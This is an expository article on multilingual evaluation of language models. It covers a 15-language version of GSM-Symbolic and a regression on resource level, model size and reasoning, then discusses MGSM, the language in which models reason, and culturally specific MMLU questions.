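The problems come from the 100 English templates of GSM-Symbolic. Enevoldsen and colleagues produced each template in English, German, Dutch, Danish, Icelandic, French, Italian, Russian, Ukrainian, Estonian, Arabic, Hindi, Marathi, Chinese and Japanese. Each template has 20 versions in every language, for a total of 30,000 problems. The five Germanic languages are closely related but range from about 300,000 speakers (Icelandic) to a billion (English). This helps separate the effect of how much text is available from the effect of grammar.

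A language model drafted the translations, and native speakers corrected them and replaced currencies, units and cultural references with local ones. To check that the change of units gave no language an advantage, the team made a metric version of the English problems. The models' average scores on the original and metric versions agreed to within one percentage point. The native speakers' corrections did make a difference in Icelandic, where average scores on the uncorrected drafts and the corrected problems were not equivalent by the same standard.

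Automatic tests confirmed that each template reproduces its original question when given the original values, which the toy template in GSM-Symbolic could not do. Claude Opus 4.8 then attempted 20 versions of each problem, and people reviewed every template on which it made a mistake. As with the correction of MGSM, using a model's mistakes to choose what to review could remove fair but hard questions. In this case, however, native speakers made the corrections, and Claude was not among the models tested.

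Those were 35 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all finetuned to follow instructions. Eleven of them ran both with and without extended reasoning, which makes 46 setups. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Reasoning | English | Average of the other 14 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | On | 98.0% | 94.7% | 90.2% (Marathi) |
| Qwen 3 32B | On | 97.5% | 92.8% | 89.5% (Icelandic) |
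| Qwen 3 32B | Off | 96.1% | 90.5% | 85.5% (Icelandic) |
| Gemma 3 27B | Off | 96.5% | 90.7% | 86.7% (Marathi) |
| Gemma 3 4B | Off | 87.1% | 71.2% | 50.7% (Marathi) |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | On | 90.3% | 74.4% | 41.8% (Icelandic) |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | Off | 83.1% | 55.6% | 23.4% (Icelandic) |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Off | 96.4% | 73.2% | 19.3% (Estonian) |
| EuroLLM 22B | Off | 63.0% | 50.1% | 2.1% (Marathi) |
| Apertus 70B | Off | 22.7% | 58.5% | 22.7% (English) |

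### Separating the influences

Several things vary at once in such a table. Enevoldsen and colleagues separated them with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates the chance of a correct answer from fixed and random effects. Fixed effects, such as the benefit of a larger model, work the same way throughout. Random effects adjust for particular cases, such as an unusually hard template or a model that is better than its size suggests. Without these adjustments, seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 would count as seven independent pieces of evidence, although they share most of their training.

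If π is the probability of a correct answer, the regression is

log(π / (1 − π)) = x·β + u_family + u_model + u_variant + u_template + u_language + u_model×language

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 at 50% accuracy and about 2.2 at 90%. The vector x contains the features of the model and the language, and β contains their coefficients. Each u is a random effect drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. A variant is a model with reasoning either on or off, and the last term covers effects specific to one model in one language.

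Resource level, the amount of text available in a language, shows how to read a coefficient. The measure is the number of pages in that language in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, on a logarithmic scale. Its coefficient is 0.773 for each standard deviation, and one standard deviation is a factor of about 7.3 in the number of pages. Suppose that a model of average size (about 7 billion parameters), with reasoning off, solves half the problems in some language. In an otherwise similar language with 7.3 times as many pages, its expected accuracy would be

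1 / (1 + e^(−0.773)) = 68.4%

The same step would raise a score of 90% only to 95.1%. The table converts the four main coefficients in this way:

| Feature | Change | Coefficient | Accuracy, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 3.6 times as many parameters | 1.77 | 85% |
| Resource level | 7.3 times as many web pages | 0.77 | 68% |
| Reasoning | On instead of off | 0.67 | 66% |
| Typological distance from English | 0.14 more | −0.25 | 44% |

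Typological distance measures how much a language's grammar differs from English grammar, using 103 features such as word order and case marking. Languages farther from English on this measure also tend to need more tokens for the same text (a correlation of 0.8), so the regression cannot show whether the grammar or the extra tokens cause the difficulty.

Model size ranks first partly because the models vary so much in size. The largest has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, so one standard deviation is a large difference, and a narrower range of sizes would have produced a smaller coefficient. None of the four coefficients measures a causal effect. Languages with many web pages also differ from the rest in other ways, such as how much instruction data developers have written for them.

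The paper gives the size coefficient as 1.77 in the abstract and 1.88 in the discussion of the results. The 1.77 comes from the full regression (1.768 in the detailed estimates). The 1.88 matches a separate fit that leaves out reasoning (1.881), although the discussion prints it beside coefficients from the full regression. The paper's claim that doubling a model's size has about the same effect as four doublings of the available text, or 15 times as much, also seems to come from the fit without reasoning. The full regression gives about three and a half doublings, or 11 times as much.

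### Who gains most from size and reasoning

The regression also includes interactions, which show whether one influence depends on another. Resource level matters less for larger models (an interaction of −0.27) and for models with reasoning on (−0.20). Its coefficient falls from 0.77 for the average model without reasoning to about 0.26 for a model with 32 billion parameters and reasoning on. Both effects appear in Qwen 3, where turning reasoning on narrowed the gap between English and the other languages from 27.5 to 16.0 points for the version with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 5.6 to 4.7 points for the one with 32 billion.

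The interaction with size could be an artifact of a ceiling on scores, since a large model that already scores 98% in English can improve much only in other languages. Enevoldsen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the 20 setups that scored below 90% in English. The interaction shrank from −0.27 to −0.19 but remained clear. They could not repeat the check for reasoning because too few of these models had been run both with and without it. Neither size nor reasoning reliably reduced the disadvantage of languages typologically distant from English.

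According to the abstract, a 32-billion-parameter model in Marathi performs like a 10-billion-parameter one in English. This estimate comes from the regression, and the actual scores in Marathi are often worse. Gemma 3 27B scored 86.7% in Marathi, about the same as Gemma 3 4B in English (87.1%), although it is nearly seven times as large, not about three. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 72.0% in Marathi, below the 81.5% of the 3-billion-parameter version in English. The estimate weighs resource level against size and appears to ignore typological distance, which may be one reason it is too favourable. Some model families did better in Marathi, and the Qwen 3 models scored lower in Icelandic than in Marathi.

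Accuracy fell by 3.1 points when the numbers in the questions changed, with the smallest drop in English (1.7 points) and the largest in Russian (5.5). Neither a language's resource level nor its typological distance predicted the size of the drop. *MGSM-Pro* had concluded that models are less robust in low-resource languages, but its clearest cases were Igbo, Yoruba and Twi, which this set does not include.

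### Where the accuracy is lost

A wrong answer in Marathi could come from misreading the question, from bad arithmetic or from a reply in the wrong form. To find where errors begin, Enevoldsen and colleagues searched each reply for the numbers that the solution takes from the question and for the solution's intermediate results. In a fit that left out reasoning, the coefficient for resource level was 0.30 for the numbers taken from the question, 0.42 for the intermediate results and 0.71 for the final answer. Models therefore did worse in low-resource languages from the first stage, and the gap widened at each later stage.

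The last increase is hard to interpret because of the scoring. The first two stages count a number anywhere in the reply, but the prompt asked for the final answer inside a LaTeX box, and an answer the program could not read counted as wrong. The share of replies with a box ranged from 94.5% in German to 77.1% in Marathi, so average accuracy in Marathi could hardly exceed 77%, however good the arithmetic was. Enevoldsen and colleagues regard following the format as part of the task. That is reasonable for someone choosing a model, but the 0.77 for resource level therefore measures more than the transfer of arithmetic.

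### Predicting a language left out of the analysis

The team left out one language at a time, fitted the regression to the other 14 and predicted each model's score in the missing one. The average error was 5.98 percentage points. Assuming instead that a model would match its average in the other languages gave an error of about 10 points. The error in predicting the average score of all the models in a language was 3.17 points.

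A small test in the new language improves the estimate, provided that it is not too small:

| Templates measured in the new language | Error for one model | Error for the average of all models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.98 | 3.17 |
| 1 | 8.38 | 6.66 |
| 2 | 7.02 | 4.35 |
| 5 | 5.63 | 3.29 |
| 10 | 4.19 | 2.38 |
| 20 | 2.73 | 1.44 |

Using one or two templates made the prediction worse, presumably because a single problem can be unusually easy or hard for a model in that language. Using ten templates, with 20 versions of each, reduced the prediction error for one model to 4.19 points. A developer would need to translate only ten problems, which is far less work than building a benchmark. A model's score in one language is still uncertain with all 100 templates, with a standard error of 2.29 points.

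Predictions that are off by six points on average can still be very wrong for particular models. The language features account for 92% of the variation in the languages' average difficulty, but only 23% of the variation specific to a model and language pair. They can predict that Estonian will be harder than German for most models, but could not predict that Olmo 3.1 32B, which scored 96.4% in English, would score only 19.3% in Estonian.

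One reason is that the regression uses the same number of web pages for every model, regardless of what its developers trained it on. EuroLLM, designed for European languages, solved almost no problems in Marathi. The Olmo models' training data was about 90% English, and they had some of the largest gaps between English and the other languages. Enevoldsen and colleagues expect that figures for each model's own training data would improve the predictions, but many developers do not publish them.

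Apertus 70B scored 23% in English, where the regression predicted 75%, although it averaged 58.5% in the other languages. Because it can solve these problems in Danish and Hindi, the form of its English replies is a more plausible cause of the low score than its arithmetic, but the paper does not settle the question. For anyone choosing a model, cases like these are a good reason to run at least the ten templates before relying on the prediction.

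### Three findings about rare languages

The importance of resource level seems to contradict two earlier results. In 2022, PaLM's accuracy on MGSM hardly depended on how common a language was in its training data. In 2025, after Google researchers corrected MGSM, the differences in accuracy between languages nearly disappeared for the strongest models.

PaLM was unusually good at rare languages for its time. In *mCoT*, Lai and Nissim (2024) gave the same problems to open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, which did clearly better in common languages than in rare ones. Qwen-7B scored above 30% in most of the common languages and below 10% in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. Qwen-72B and Mixtral 8x7B equalled or beat PaLM in the common languages but did worse than PaLM in the rare ones.

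PaLM's size, 540 billion parameters, could explain much of why its scores are so even. In the 2026 regression, the effect of resource level shrinks as models grow. Extended to PaLM's size, the formula gives a coefficient of about −0.1, or practically no effect. But the largest model in the data has 72 billion parameters, and a straight line may not hold so far beyond that, so the calculation shows only that the two findings are compatible. Faulty translations are a less likely explanation. In Peter and colleagues' results for GPT-5 with the improved scoring program, correcting the questions added an average of 6.1 points in the six more common languages and 4.7 in the four rarer ones. That difference is too small to have hidden a large gap.

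Finetuning on translated examples, like increasing a model's size, can help close the gap between languages. Lai and Nissim machine-translated about 580,000 English training examples into the ten other languages of MGSM and finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the result. It scored 67.2% in Swahili, 63.8% in French and 71.6% in English, well above PaLM in all three. Common Crawl counts don't include such training, which is another reason a language's resource level is a poor predictor of how a particular model will do in it.

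The 2025 finding depends partly on how close the scores are to 100%. For a model with 98% accuracy in one language, even the full coefficient of 0.77 would add only 1.1 points in a language with seven times as many pages. MGSM is too small to detect that difference reliably. Peter and colleagues warn that a test with more room for improvement might still reveal large gaps. The error rates of Qwen 3.5 27B suggest the same. It scored 98.0% in English and 90.2% in Marathi, which look fairly close, but it made nearly five times as many mistakes in Marathi.

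Results also depend on which languages are tested, and MGSM's rare languages are not among the rarest. *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* also tested PaLM on XCOPA, a set of two-choice questions about cause and effect on which guessing would score 50%. With reasoning in English, PaLM scored between 85.4% and 97.4% in ten of the languages, including Swahili, but 66.8% in Quechua, a language of the Andes. DeepSeek V3 showed a similar pattern in later tests. It scored 95.2% in Swahili on the corrected MGSM, but in the MGSM-Pro team's tests it got about half of the original questions wrong in Twi.

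The three findings are broadly consistent. Resource level matters most for small models that do not reason at length, and its effect weakens in larger ones. Among the largest models, the effect is too small for an easy test to detect, though it can still be large in languages that such tests leave out. Enevoldsen and colleagues tested no closed models, so their results do not show how much of the effect remains in the leading systems of 2026.

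### The language of reasoning

A model can answer a Thai question correctly after reasoning in English. PaLM did slightly better when it reasoned in English than when it reasoned in the language of the question. But a user who reads only Thai cannot follow the English steps or check them for mistakes.

Ordinary MGSM scores ignore the difference. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) therefore adds two measures. Language accuracy is the share of replies in the language of the question, as judged by a language-identification program f. Joint accuracy requires both the right language and the right answer:

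A_joint = (1 / N) · Σ 1[f(oₙ) = lₙ] · 1[âₙ = aₙ]

Here oₙ is the model's reply to question n, lₙ is the language of the question, âₙ is the model's answer and aₙ is the correct answer. Several well-known models, including Llama 3 70B, had much lower joint accuracy than ordinary accuracy because they often reasoned in a language other than the question's, even though the prompt contained worked examples in the question's language.

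Training can cause this habit. The paper compares several ways of training Qwen 2.5 7B further, starting with finetuning on 1,000 mathematics problems with long English solutions. "English" below is ordinary accuracy on GSM8K, and the other two columns are averages for MGSM:

| Training | English | Language accuracy | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 81.2% | 99.0% | 58.1% |
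| English solutions | 87.2% | 31.0% | 21.9% |
| Solutions translated into ten languages | 84.3% | 99.7% | 45.0% |
| M2A, the paper's own method | 87.3% | 97.8% | 58.1% |

Training on English solutions improved the model's mathematics in English but led it to reason in the wrong language on more than two thirds of the MGSM questions. After training on machine-translated solutions, the model reasoned in the right language again but gave fewer correct answers. Oddly, after this training its language accuracy on the English questions averaged only 66.7% over three runs, with a standard error of 33.3 points, which is possible only if the model answered every English question in another language in one of the runs.

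M2A combines finetuning on the English solutions with reinforcement learning that rewards the model for staying in the language of the question and for steps that resemble those of the reference solution. It kept the gain in English and repaired the damage that the English solutions had done in the other languages. However, the gain did not carry over to those languages, and joint accuracy on MGSM was no higher than that of the original model.

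The written steps may also differ from what happens inside the model. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* cites work by Schut and colleagues, who found signs that multilingual models often pass through English in their internal representations. Making a model write in Thai gives the user steps to check, but the model may not have worked the problem out in Thai.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, tested whether a mixture of languages could help. They put the same questions to three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters in 17 languages, and counted a question as solved if at least one of the answers was right. On the science questions of GPQA, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 70.0% with four randomly chosen languages, compared with 65.9% for four attempts in English. With 17 attempts, the advantage of using many languages was nearly 10 points.

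This measure rewards varied answers as well as good reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so four random guesses would include the right one 68% of the time. If translation makes a model's wrong answers more varied, the score rises even if the model is no better at recognising the right answer. A majority vote removes this advantage. With it, answers in four languages scored 51.7%, slightly below the 53.6% for four attempts in English. Gao and colleagues also had the model judge its own answers and prompted it to choose a language, but neither method gave a consistent gain. They describe the higher score as an upper limit that nobody yet knows how to reach.

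On this evidence, reasoning in the user's language makes the steps easier to check but can reduce accuracy to some extent, mainly in models whose reasoning training was in English. It is uncertain how much accuracy current models would lose, because the experiments used models that newer ones have since outperformed, and because the limit on reply length can also determine the outcome of such comparisons, as Goyal and Ray found for MGSM.

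### Knowledge tied to a place

Arithmetic suits these comparisons because the right answer does not depend on the country, but for the same reason it does not test local knowledge. A model may solve word problems in Swahili and still know little about Kenyan law. Translating an English knowledge test into Swahili would not measure that knowledge either.

Developers often translate MMLU's exam questions to compare a model's performance across languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) examined how many of these questions depend on cultural knowledge. At least three people reviewed each question in a sample of 50 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. By majority vote, they judged that 28% of the questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions tied to one region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe, and 86.5% of the cultural labels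 were for Western culture. Such a question may still test a model's knowledge of the United States when it is translated into Swahili.

The team then tested 14 models from 2024 in 42 languages and compared their rankings on the whole reviewed sample with their rankings on the culturally specific questions and on the rest. The models' changes in rank added up to an average of 7.3 places per language on the culturally specific questions and 3.7 on the others. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that cultural content distorts rankings. Some of the difference was inevitable, though, because the other questions made up 72% of the sample, so the rankings on them were bound to resemble the overall rankings. More than half of the culturally specific questions also come from the humanities, compared with a tenth of the others, so some of the movement may reflect how well each model handles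 the humanities relative to other subjects.

The subjects also explain why models scored higher on average on the culturally specific questions. The remaining questions include much more science and medicine, which were harder for the models. In a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind per language, the culturally specific ones were harder.

Global MMLU labels these questions so that testers can report the two parts separately, but it does not replace questions about American history with questions about other countries' history. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* introduces GeoFact-X, a set of 3,000 questions about the United States, India, Japan, Kenya and Thailand, each available in all five countries' main languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the questions, and fluent speakers checked those in the test portion. A tester can ask about Kenya in both Swahili and English to find out whether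 a model lacks the knowledge or only has trouble with the language.
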